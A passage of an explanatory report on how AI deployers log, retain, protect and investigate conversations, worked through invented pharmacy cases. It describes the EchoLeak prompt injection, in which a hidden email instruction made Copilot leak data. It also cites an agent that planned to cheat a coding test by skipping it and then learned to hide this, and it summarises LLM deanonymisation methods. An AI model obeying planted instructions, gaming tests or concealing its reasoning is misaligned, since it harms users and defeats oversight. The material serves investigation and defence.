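OpenAI then used the sample it had fought to keep private in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October 23 brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. OpenAI adds that the publishers' experts found similarly low rates.

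The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from using the sample at all. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In their view, the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. If so, the low count of verbatim copies could still be accurate for answers ChatGPT gave from its training, but it would be weaker evidence about answers that drew on the publishers' websites. The publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions in early November, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

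Both sides' figures depend on what OpenAI deleted and when. A deployer can reduce this problem with little effort by logging the date of each deletion, the number of records deleted and the reason (a user's request, the end of the retention period or an error). An expert could then estimate how much the surviving conversations differ from the full set, even without the deleted text.

### Police, regulators and the Tumbler Ridge account

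Police and regulators cannot obtain records from a provider that has already deleted them. All of the retention policies make exceptions for legal duties, so a valid demand can make a provider keep an existing record for longer. In the US, police generally need a warrant to make a communications company hand over the content of stored messages, while a subpoena can be enough for basic account details. If the provider has deleted the text, investigators will turn to the deployer. For request B, the deployer is the pharmacy, which has the parent's question, account and perhaps home address.

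Providers sometimes have to report content without being asked. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, which is why zero data retention doesn't cover flagged images. The company has more discretion over threats of violence, and must decide when a flagged account justifies calling the police.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that it had flagged over violent content. In February 2026, the account's user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said it had considered contacting the police when it banned the account, but had concluded that the account did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the police only after the attack. Canadian politicians argued that it should have warned them beforehand.

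The case for a warning looks stronger in hindsight than it may have in June 2025, because the public never hears about banned users who harmed nobody. If the threshold for warnings were low, police would go to many of those users' homes. But false alarms from automatic filters are less of a concern in this case, because OpenAI had gone beyond the automatic flag and judged the account serious enough to ban.

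To settle such a dispute, an investigator would need the chats and a record of the decision that shows what the reviewers read, which threshold they applied, who decided against contacting the police and why. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the reviewers misjudged the account or correctly applied a threshold that was too high, and the public would want a different remedy in each case.

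### A refusal log can look like a list of suspects

The pharmacy's refusal log poses the same danger on a smaller scale. Kamimura's format has an optional customer code, and anyone who sorts the denials by this code gets a list of people who apparently asked how to hurt someone. If the pharmacy sends the provider an identifier for each customer, as OpenAI suggests, the provider can make a similar list from all its own flags.

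On the invented day with 52 refusals, pharmacists judged 30 of the questions legitimate. If the police had asked for that day's log before the review, more than half of the entries would have been about people who had done nothing wrong. The other 22 questions deserved a refusal, but some would have come from novelists, students, or people testing the assistant, with no plan to poison anyone.

At a provider's scale, a much smaller share of flags is correct, because real attackers are so rare. If ten of 100 million users are planning an attack, a filter that catches nine of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users will also flag about 10,000 people who are not planning one. Fewer than one flag in a thousand is then correct. Human reviewers can remove many of the errors, but only if they can still read the text.

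If Anthropic deletes a flagged question after two years and keeps its score for the full seven, the score will exist without the question for five years. All that remained of a request like B would be a high harm score, and no one could read the question and see that it came from a worried parent. This can happen even to customers with zero data retention, because Anthropic keeps classifier results to enforce its usage policy. There are good reasons to keep scores longer than text, since they reveal less and can expose a pattern of abuse, but a score that someone may later use against a person should expire with the text unless a reviewer has confirmed it.

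The pharmacy can apply the same rule to its own log. It can remove the customer's code from a denial as soon as a pharmacist finds the question legitimate. If the police ask about one customer, it can give them that customer's records with the reviews attached, rather than a list of everyone the filter blocked.

### Do people ask differently when they know about the log?

The best-known evidence predates chatbots. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney compared views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when the press revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell, which suggests that people avoided lawful reading because it might look suspicious. But other events can change how much people read about terrorism, and fear of an intelligence agency may differ from unease about a company's log.

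Chatbots could produce a stronger effect, because a question typed in full sentences reveals more than a page view, or a weaker one, because many people treat a chat as private and never read the retention policy. Use of ChatGPT's temporary chats would be a rough measure of how many users care about privacy. OpenAI gave the publishers usage figures in the copyright case, but they are redacted in the July motion. The figures would also include people who only wanted a tidy chat history.

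If the assistant's first screen announced that the pharmacy stores all questions and may pass them to the police, the parent in request B, who had just given a child too much paracetamol, might hesitate to ask. The pharmacy could test milder wordings by showing different notices to randomly chosen groups of visitors and comparing how many in each group ask about overdoses, pregnancy or psychiatric medicines. It would have to compare group totals because its log has no entries for questions that people decided not to ask.

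## How can logs be made less revealing and still be useful?

The parent in request B might ask more freely if the pharmacy's log revealed less about its customers. Engineers can make a log less revealing in several ways, but most make an investigator's work harder. The methods also protect against different people. For example, a method that stops a thief from reading a stolen copy of the log may not stop an employee who holds the keys.

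| Method | Protects against | What an investigator loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omitting content | Everyone | The wording, permanently |
| Redacting identifiers | People who skim the log or search it for a name | Details the redactor removed by mistake |
| Plain hash | People who can't guess the prompt | The wording; can only test guesses |
| Keyed hash | Anyone without the key | The wording; needs the key even to test guesses |
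| Encryption with a key per customer | A thief without the keys | Nothing until someone destroys the key, then all the text |
| Separate stores for identity and content | Someone who gets into one store | Some time |
| Access that needs two parties | One dishonest employee | More time; the text, if either party loses its part of the key |

### Omitting and redacting text

Nobody can steal or demand text that the harness never stored, and many logging libraries leave content out unless a developer opts in. Without the text of request A, an investigator could still see that edition 3 was in the prompt, if the harness had recorded the edition. But they wouldn't know that the customer took lithium, so they would have no reason to think the reply was dangerous.

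Redaction keeps the text but replaces the identifying parts. A program typically finds items such as names, addresses and phone numbers and replaces them with placeholders like "[PERSON]". *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) reports that such programs miss references that are embedded in other text or spread over several turns, and remove harmless text that looks sensitive. Redaction also destroys useful structure. In the paper's tests, AI agents working from transcripts with generic placeholders completed only 2.5% of their tasks. The agents did almost as well as with the original text when they used Xia and Park's own method, which labels each hidden item by type and links repeated mentions.

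An investigator would have a similar problem if a redactor replaced every medicine in request A with "[MEDICINE]", because nobody could then tell that the leaflet lacked the lithium warning. The pharmacy should therefore redact references to people but keep the names of medicines, even though a rare medicine can help identify a customer.

### Why a plain hash is weak

A computer can test ten million likely prompts against a hash in one second. Parents ask about a paracetamol overdose in a limited number of ways, and trying each with every plausible value for the child's weight adds little work. If the harness hashes the full prompt instead of just the typed question, an outsider also has to guess the standing instructions and leaflet passages, but the pharmacy's own engineers already have them.

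A longer hash doesn't help, because the prompts are still easy to guess. Adding a different random value to each prompt before hashing, and storing that value in the log, helps a little. The attacker then has to hash the whole list of guesses again for every entry, which takes about 17 minutes for a day's log of 1,000 requests.

Kamimura, whose refusal format requires a prompt hash, suggests access controls, limits on the number of queries, and deleting events after a time. Access controls and query limits stop working once someone has copied the log. Deletion conflicts with the retention periods he suggests, which range from at least six months for voluntary use to at least five years where accountability matters most.

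A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation. This protects the parent from an outsider who steals the log but not the key. The outsider can't test any guesses, because a 256-bit key has far too many possible values to try. The pharmacy can still run the same list in a few seconds with its key, and so can anyone who can make the pharmacy use it.

Neither kind of hash lets an investigator read a prompt that nobody kept. Without a copy or a good guess to check against the log, the investigator learns only that some prompt existed. Even a customer's own copy will not match the log if it differs by a single comma.

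### Encryption and divided access

Encryption keeps the text readable for those with the key. The pharmacy could encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and store the keys away from the log. To delete a customer's records, it would destroy that customer's key. Every copy of the records, including those in backups, would then be unreadable, provided no copy of the key survives. Google Cloud erases storage hardware this way and notes that NIST recognises the method.

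*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling which tools an agent may use, combines such deletion with a permanent record of decisions. After the retention period, the system clears the encrypted content but keeps each row, so an auditor can still prove that a decision happened and what the outcome was. A hash chain links the rows, reveals later changes and stays valid after the deletion. But the chain relies on a digest of the content, and if that digest is a plain hash, someone could still guess the deleted prompt. The pharmacy could avoid this by computing the digest with a second secret key for each customer and destroying both keys together.

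A company can split its log into two stores, one linking codes to customers and the other holding the conversations under those codes. An engineer can then study the leaflet search without seeing names, and the employee who warns customers about edition 3 can look up their contact details without reading their questions. An investigator with permission for both stores can rejoin them. The coded data may still be personal data in law.

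The pharmacy can also require two people to cooperate before anyone reads the text. One way is to generate a random string R as long as the encryption key K, give R to the pharmacy's privacy officer, and give K ⊕ R to an outside auditor. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Each part alone reveals nothing about K, but the two people can recover it by combining their parts, because (K ⊕ R) ⊕ R = K. This doesn't protect the text if they collude or if a court orders both to cooperate.

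An outside auditor may not need to read the text. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes that an audit service use homomorphic encryption to calculate risk scores on encrypted data without decrypting it. The system first shortens the context and turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. According to the paper, embeddings can reveal sensitive parts of the original text, and encryption can't restore information lost in this step. If the shortened version of request A left out the lithium, the score could not reflect the danger.

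### Identifying people from redacted text

Redaction used to protect most people because identifying someone from the remaining details took hours of skilled work. Language models with web search have greatly reduced that work. Anthropic published redacted interviews with 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) tried to identify the interviewees in 24 of the scientists' interviews and succeeded with six by matching the projects they described to published papers.

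In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of these to be right but could not confirm this. They then tested the agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, the agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to identify than most.

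Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested redaction more directly. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and asked 15 configurations of AI models to identify the people. The best five each identified 47–48%. Three open-weight models identified 15–28% even without web search, using what they had learned in training.

For the test of defences, Wen and Li chose 143 interviews that at least one configuration had solved, and ran 12 configurations on them:

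| Defence | Average share identified |
| --- | --- |
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% |
| Mask named entities | 62.0% |
| Mask named entities, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Redact passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replace personal details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |

Even with named entities masked, at least one configuration identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Much of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a time period. False details worked about as well as redacting the marked passages, but they would be dangerous in a log because an investigator could mistake a false age or illness for evidence, whereas a redaction leaves a visible gap.

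These percentages overstate the risk for ordinary customers, because everyone in the test had a public presence online. When Wen and Li searched for all 1,250 people in Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 matches that passed their checks (3.4%). A short question about ibuprofen would usually contain even less information that could identify someone through a search engine.

But someone trying to identify a customer may have more useful data than the open web, such as the customer's earlier chats. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) considered the case of an AI company that has old chats under users' names and receives new ones without names. They took real chats from two public collections, treated the latest quarter as anonymous, and matched each new chat to earlier ones by comparing embeddings. They set the matching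 threshold so that no more than 10% of users without earlier chats were wrongly matched to someone. At that threshold, they correctly linked at least one chat for 50–75% of about 30 programmers, and for up to 10% of the 500 to 1,500 users of a general chatbot. Random guessing did so for at most 5% of the programmers and 1% of the chatbot users.

The general chats were short, with a median of 45 words. Rewriting them in a uniform style or removing identifying details did little to protect users, partly because one correctly linked chat is enough to expose someone. Older comparison data worked less well for linking chats, so the pharmacy has a reason to delete old conversations even if it has removed the names from new ones.

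A wrong match can be as harmful as a correct one. When Wen and Li's search results contained the right person but the model chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. If someone used this method on the pharmacy's refusal log, they could link an uninvolved person to a question labelled "HARM_TO_OTHERS".

### Reporting patterns instead of conversations

Many questions about a log concern patterns, so the people asking them don't need to read any conversations. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe its steps:

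1. A model summarises features of each conversation, such as the task, and leaves out private details.
2. The system converts the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones. It drops groups with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A second model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. Another check removes descriptions that still contain private information.
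5. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can explore.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy of 5,000 conversations at several stages, using a model that rated text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and no group description scored 3 or lower. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but it can miss the same private details as the models it checks.

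Clio could show the pharmacy that its filter often blocks parents' questions about overdoses. Anthropic used it similarly and found that its own filters wrongly flagged job applications and statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. But a single case like request B would never appear. If the pharmacy required 50 customers in each group and the filter blocked two such questions a day, the pattern would take at least 25 days to show. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace the results back to accounts.

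Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each but gave them only grouped results. If a researcher worded a question badly, the tool could sort conversations into misleading categories, and the mistake was hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

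Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the specialists identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, consider this audit too narrow because it didn't test what happens when an attacker plants conversations in the data. They tried this on their own copy of Clio, using 1,000 public chats, plus invented medical chats as the targets. Knowing a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the illness in 39% of cases when the copy used Claude models, compared with 22% when guessing from those facts alone. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, a cautious version of the attack recovered the illness for only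 2% of targets, but every answer it gave was correct. They left out Clio's final privacy check in the main experiments, but found in a separate test that such checks miss serious leaks.

Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical, because planted chats would have to be randomly sampled from a huge volume of traffic and then get past human review. That defence is reasonable for Anthropic but would be much weaker for the pharmacy, which handles about 1,000 requests a day and might analyse all of them.

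### Differential privacy

Even a simple count can reveal something about one person. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. The tool hides the "high" category because it is too small, but a reader can work out that it contains one conversation.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to published results. Let D and D′ be two logs that are identical except for one person's records. A publishing procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

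P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The results must be almost as likely without any one person's records as with them. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

Suppose the pharmacy wants to publish how many customers had a request refused on the day of request B. The true number is 52, or 51 without the parent. The pharmacy can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. One person can change the count by at most one, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2, and the published number will be within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time.

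Suppose the pharmacy publishes 53. That result is about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely if the true count is 52 as if it is 51. A neighbour who thought there was a 50% chance that the log contained the parent's refusal could raise that estimate to at most 62%. The guarantee holds even if the neighbour knows about all the other refusals.

A rise from 52 to 80 after a filter update would still stand out from the added noise, but a rise from one to three at a single branch could easily be noise. Repeated publication weakens the protection because the values of ε add up. For a customer who appears every day, thirty daily counts at ε = 0.5 give a total of 15, and e^15 is more than three million, so the guarantee offers very little protection. Publishing one monthly count of affected customers would be safer.

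Tamkin and colleagues decided against formal privacy guarantees because they are hard to apply to rich text descriptions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) showed one way to apply them. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, selects keywords from noisy counts, and has a model write the descriptions from those keywords. *SHIP* (2026), a newer method of this type, considers five approaches with strict guarantees, including Urania. None of these methods can help with request A, because differential privacy is designed to hide whether any one person's conversation is in the data.

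### Three retention designs

The pharmacy has to keep individual records, at least for a while, to investigate individual cases. The table compares three designs, using invented retention periods. The first deletes everything after 30 days. The second deletes content after 30 days but keeps metadata for two years. The third is the same as the second, except that it keeps content for a year if the uncertainty score was high or a filter refused the request.

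| Later question | Everything for 30 days | Metadata for two years | Content for a year after a trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, day 20: why did the assistant call the medicines safe together? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, week 6: which leaflet edition was in the prompt? | No | Yes, if the harness recorded it | Yes, if the harness recorded it |
| A, week 6: who else received answers based on that edition? | No | Yes, while the account codes remain | Yes, while the account codes remain |
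| A, week 6: what exactly did the customer ask, and what was the reply? | No | No | No; nothing triggered longer storage |
| B, week 8: did the provider's filter block the reply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| B, week 8: was the question legitimate? | No | Only if a pharmacist reviewed it in time | Yes |
| Month 12: did refusals rise after a filter update? | No | Yes | Yes |

The first design is the simplest to explain to customers, but investigators can't use it to answer questions that come up after the first month. With the second, they can answer most questions about causes if someone chose the right metadata in advance. Metadata can be sensitive too. Kamimura warns that timestamps reveal patterns of activity and that session codes link requests. If the search had also returned a leaflet about lithium, anyone reading the log could guess from the leaflet's identifier alone what the customer was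 taking.

### Who the trigger misses

The third design keeps the parent's question but loses the conversation in request A, where the customer came to harm. That conversation had an uncertainty score of 0.00, and no filter blocked it.

In the earlier calibration example, if the pharmacy kept only the answers in the lowest-confidence group, it would lose the text of 81 of the 102 wrong answers. Those 81 were given with higher confidence, so the people who received them had the least reason to save a copy or complain within 30 days.

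A refusal trigger also misses partial answers, refusals that the model writes as ordinary text, and harmful requests that the filter lets through. It may miss some kinds of request much more often than others. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's filters had flagged only 31% of one group of role-play chats with sensitive themes, although a separate model had rated the group as concerning. They also found that the filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

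The same trigger also keeps the text of legitimate questions. There were 30 of these on the day with 52 refusals, and the third design would store each one for a year unless the pharmacy deleted it after a pharmacist's review.

Events outside the system, such as a customer's complaint, a doctor's report or the withdrawal of a leaflet, could fill some of the gaps by stopping the deletion of related conversations. If the pharmacy discovered the problem with edition 3 on day 25, it could save the text of every request from the previous 25 days that had used that edition. If it discovered the problem on day 45, it would already have lost the text of request A.

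A random sample doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. If the pharmacy kept 5% of all conversations for a year, request A would have a 5% chance of being among them. But if edition 3 had led to 40 wrong answers, the chance of keeping at least one would be about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The investigator could then read an example of the mistake and use the metadata to find the other affected customers. The drawback is that the pharmacy would also keep some ordinary customers' questions for a year.

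## What can an investigator learn from the logs after an incident?

Suppose the customer in request A rarely needs ibuprofen, but hurts their back eight months after the conversation. They remember that the assistant called ibuprofen safe, take it every day and end up in hospital with lithium poisoning. The hospital contacts the pharmacy, which appoints an investigator to find out what went wrong and what change would prevent another case.

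### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors stay the same from one conversation to the next, such as training data, training methods, the system prompt and the harness. Contextual factors are specific to the case and cover how the user worded the task, which tools the agent had and what information it received. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The approach comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from a company's practices to one person's mistake. In an AI incident, the chain runs from system and contextual factors to cognitive errors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for behaviour and don't assume that a model thinks as people do.

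Applied to request A, the framework gives at least four hypotheses:

| Possible cause | Group | Record that tests it | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The harness passed on only three of the five passages | System | Passages retrieved and passages sent | Drop superseded editions before cutting the list |
| The instructions restricted the model to the leaflets | System | Text and change log of version 14 | Reword the instructions |
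| The database still held edition 3 | Contextual | Edition and hash of each passage | Remove old editions |
| The model treated a missing warning as proof of safety | Cognitive | Full prompt, reply, any reasoning text | Refer the customer to a pharmacist when the leaflet is silent |

All four could be true at once, and the framework has no rule for weighing them. It is useful because it shows which record is missing. An investigator with only a log of questions and answers could not test any of the first three.

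Complete records don't guarantee an explanation. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company had all its own training records, but it could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may together have caused the flattery.

### Request A after eight months

The investigator's questions have a natural order because each answer narrows the next search. The last column assumes the pharmacy has deleted the trace.

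| Question | Field in the log | What might still answer it in month eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the customer ask, and what did the assistant reply? | Messages, with time and trace identifier | The customer's screenshot, if there is one |
| Which model version answered? | Version named in the response | Deployment records, if only one version was in use that day |
| Which instructions applied? | Prompt version | The harness's code history |
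| Which leaflet reached the model? | Edition, hash, rank, whether it entered the prompt | The database's history, which shows that edition 3 was there but not that the search returned it |
| How confident was the system? | Raw score, method, threshold | Nothing; a new run gives a new score |
| Did the reply contain a warning, or did a pharmacist step in? | Reply text, action taken, review | The customer's memory |
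| Did the pharmacy later warn people who had received edition 3? | Account codes, messages sent | Email records |

By month eight, the trace and the account code would be gone whether the pharmacy kept its logs for 30 days or six months. But if a pharmacist had noticed edition 3 in month three, a six-month log would still have held both, and the pharmacy could have warned the customer five months before the poisoning. With a 30-day log, it could have corrected the database but would not have known whom to warn.

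If the pharmacy had kept only the metadata for two years, an investigator could still show that edition 3 was in the prompt, but would have to rely on the customer's account of how the assistant used it.

### What EchoLeak left undecided

Outsiders usually have less evidence than the pharmacy's investigator. Researchers found a flaw, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

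Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to the public advisories but could only partly fill in each category. Copilot's harness had failed to filter either the malicious email or the reply that leaked data, but its design was not public. The attack came through the inbox, but the advisories gave a poor description of the kind of email that would work. On the cognitive side, the advisories left open whether the model misidentified the hidden commands as the user's own requests or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

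These two explanations call for different repairs. Marking outside text more clearly would help if the model confuses the sources, but would do little if it follows instructions in outside text even when it can tell where they came from. To decide between the explanations, an investigator would need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning text. Judging Microsoft's repair would also require the change log of its defences. Without these records, an outsider knows that the reported attack no longer works, but not whether a variant would.

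Investigating a security incident requires some log fields that investigating an ordinary fault does not. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on input from 23 experts, proposes a list of what to record when someone attacks an agent. The list adds every read from and write to memory, the chain of delegation from the person or agent that began the task, the identity under which each tool call ran, and the messages between agents. It also distinguishes what an agent was allowed to do from what it did. For example, an agent that has permission to spend money but asks a person before each purchase has less autonomy in practice than its permissions allow.

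These fields matter because a false sentence that an attacker plants in an AI system's memory in January may do no harm until September. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises such an attack.

A log containing everything on their list would be very revealing, since the list includes authentication tokens, which can work like passwords. They distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the report it hands over, partly because an attacker could provoke an incident just to get confidential details into a report. They leave open which fields should be compulsory.

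### Finding the step that went wrong

Request A has only a few steps, but an agent's log can have hundreds. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed runs of search agents averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. Reading them unaided took too long, so a language model first flagged suspicious passages, which human annotators then checked. This saves time, but it may steer people towards the passages the model flagged.

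Researchers call the search for the responsible step failure attribution. The best-known test is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built from 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They define a decisive error by what would have happened without it:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Here τ is the run as it happened, τ′ is the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15–30% of them.

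Two larger tests followed in 2026. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs whose logs include everything each component received. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presented 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reused Who&When with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5.

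| Test | Exact step found |
| --- | --- |
| Who&When, best method in 2025 | 14.2% |
| Who&When, October 2026, short logs (about 9 steps) | 43–52% |
| Who&When, October 2026, longer logs (about 29 steps) | 25–39% |
| TraceElephant, April 2026 | 30% from the log; 33% when the method could also rerun the system |
| LongRCA Bench, August 2026, subset of 200 runs | 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol; 31.5% with Kimi K3 |

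Models have become much better at finding the exact step in short logs, but in long ones they still miss it about two times in three. None of these tests includes the GPT-6 models, so accuracy may now be higher. The October range for longer logs is also rough, because the percentages imply a test of only 28 logs. Naming the responsible agent is easier than finding the step. The best 2025 method named the agent in 53.5% of cases, and Opus 5 did so in 82% of the longer logs.

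In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues found that removing the components' inputs from the logs reduced attribution accuracy from 30% to 19%. Removing descriptions of the system as well reduced it to 17%. They also judged that nobody could reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When cases, because those logs hold only outputs. These results are a strong argument for the pharmacy to store the prompt as the model received it.

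People also disagree about the exact step. When two annotators labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts resolved the disagreements before the labels became final, so these figures are not directly comparable with the models' scores. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators made a simpler judgement, whether an agent had verified its own work, and their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

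The disagreement is partly about what counts as the cause. Suppose the pharmacy had a second model that checked every answer, and it passed the answer in request A. Under LongRCA's rules, the cause is the step that introduced the error, and later steps that failed to catch it are excluded. TraceElephant's rules attribute the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker passed the answer. An investigator who names a step should therefore state which rule they used.

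A model's internal states may also hold information about a failure that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of small open models. For Qwen 7B on short logs, the classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of cases, while the model's own best answer was right in 14.3%. Part of this gap arises because the classifier had learned from labelled failures and the prompted model had not. The pharmacy cannot see the internal states of a rented model, but it can reasonably use a model that is right a third of the time to produce a shortlist of steps for a person to examine.

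### Why a replay can differ from the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should test the claim by experiment. The tester restores the agent to its earlier state, changes only the suspected item and lets the agent continue. The pharmacy, for example, would replay request A without edition 3.

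A second run can differ even if nobody changes anything, because models usually generate text partly at random. One different word can change everything after it, including which tool an agent calls.

Setting the temperature to zero, where a provider still allows it, makes the model choose the most probable token, but outputs can still vary. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. When two tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the model chooses.

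Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* concludes that varying load is the main reason hosted models give different outputs (quoted in Willison, 2025). Rounding alone does not explain the differences, since the same multiplication on the same data gave identical results 1,000 times. But the order of the additions changes with the batch size, which is the number of requests that a server processes together. The wording of the reply in request A could therefore have depended on how many other people were using the model at that moment.

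The type and number of chips in the provider's servers can also change a model's output, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), as can what earlier requests left in the server's cache, according to *Vosti* (2026). The effect may be small. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), thousands of OpenAI completions with fixed seeds diverged at only a few token positions. Providers could remove this variation by accepting slower servers. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the lab's method made 1,000 runs of one small model identical but cut the server's throughput by about 61.5%, and later work reduced that loss to about 34%.

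Bigger changes are more likely over eight months. Providers may replace the model behind an unchanged name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, or withdraw it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, separate the layers at which two runs of an agent can part ways, and note that no random seed can keep a web page or a database entry unchanged. For the pharmacy, their layers translate into a storage list:

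| What can change | What to store | Who can store it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice of tokens | Seed and sampling settings, where the provider exposes them | Pharmacy and provider |
| Server load, chips and cache | Batch, hardware and cache details | Provider |
| The model | Dated version, and the model itself | Pharmacy for the name, provider for the model |
| The prompt | Complete text as sent, with leaflets, memories and list of tools | Pharmacy |
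| The harness | Code version, retries, timeouts | Pharmacy |
| Tools | Results as returned, to play back in place of a new call | Pharmacy |

Even a careful snapshot can omit information needed to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent's test environment in 24 states, using a fixed script in place of the model and a tool that failed at random. Five copies restored from each snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when it failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and every replay matched the original run once this was added.

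An investigator who had compared only the copies would have trusted them. The investigator should therefore first replay request A with the original prompt unchanged, and compare the result with the logged reply before testing any theory.

The pharmacy cannot control the provider's servers, so it can't expect a replay to produce the same words. It can count how often the dangerous answer returns, but a rare failure may not appear in a few replays. If the assistant calls the combination safe one time in 20, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the error won't appear in any of ten replays. The investigator would need 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the investigator can use replays on its successor to test whether today's assistant is safe, but not to explain the old answer.

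### What the reasoning text is worth

If the log contains the model's reasoning, replays may seem unnecessary. Suppose the model wrote, in effect, "the leaflet lists no problem with lithium, so the combination is safe". That would point an investigator directly to edition 3 of the leaflet and to the model's mistake of treating a missing warning as evidence of safety.

Reasoning text has exposed misconduct. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent that wrote out a plan to cheat on a coding evaluation by skipping the tests. But the same research found that when developers penalised a model for such thoughts in training, it could learn to hide the behaviour. Ezell and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, and their written explanations almost never mentioned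 the pattern.

A model's logged reasoning is therefore better evidence that there was a fault than that there wasn't. A written plan to cheat is hard to dismiss if the model then cheats, but a plausible explanation may leave out what influenced the output. In request A, the sentence about the leaflet is a good reason to run the replay without edition 3 before testing other causes.

### Raine v. OpenAI

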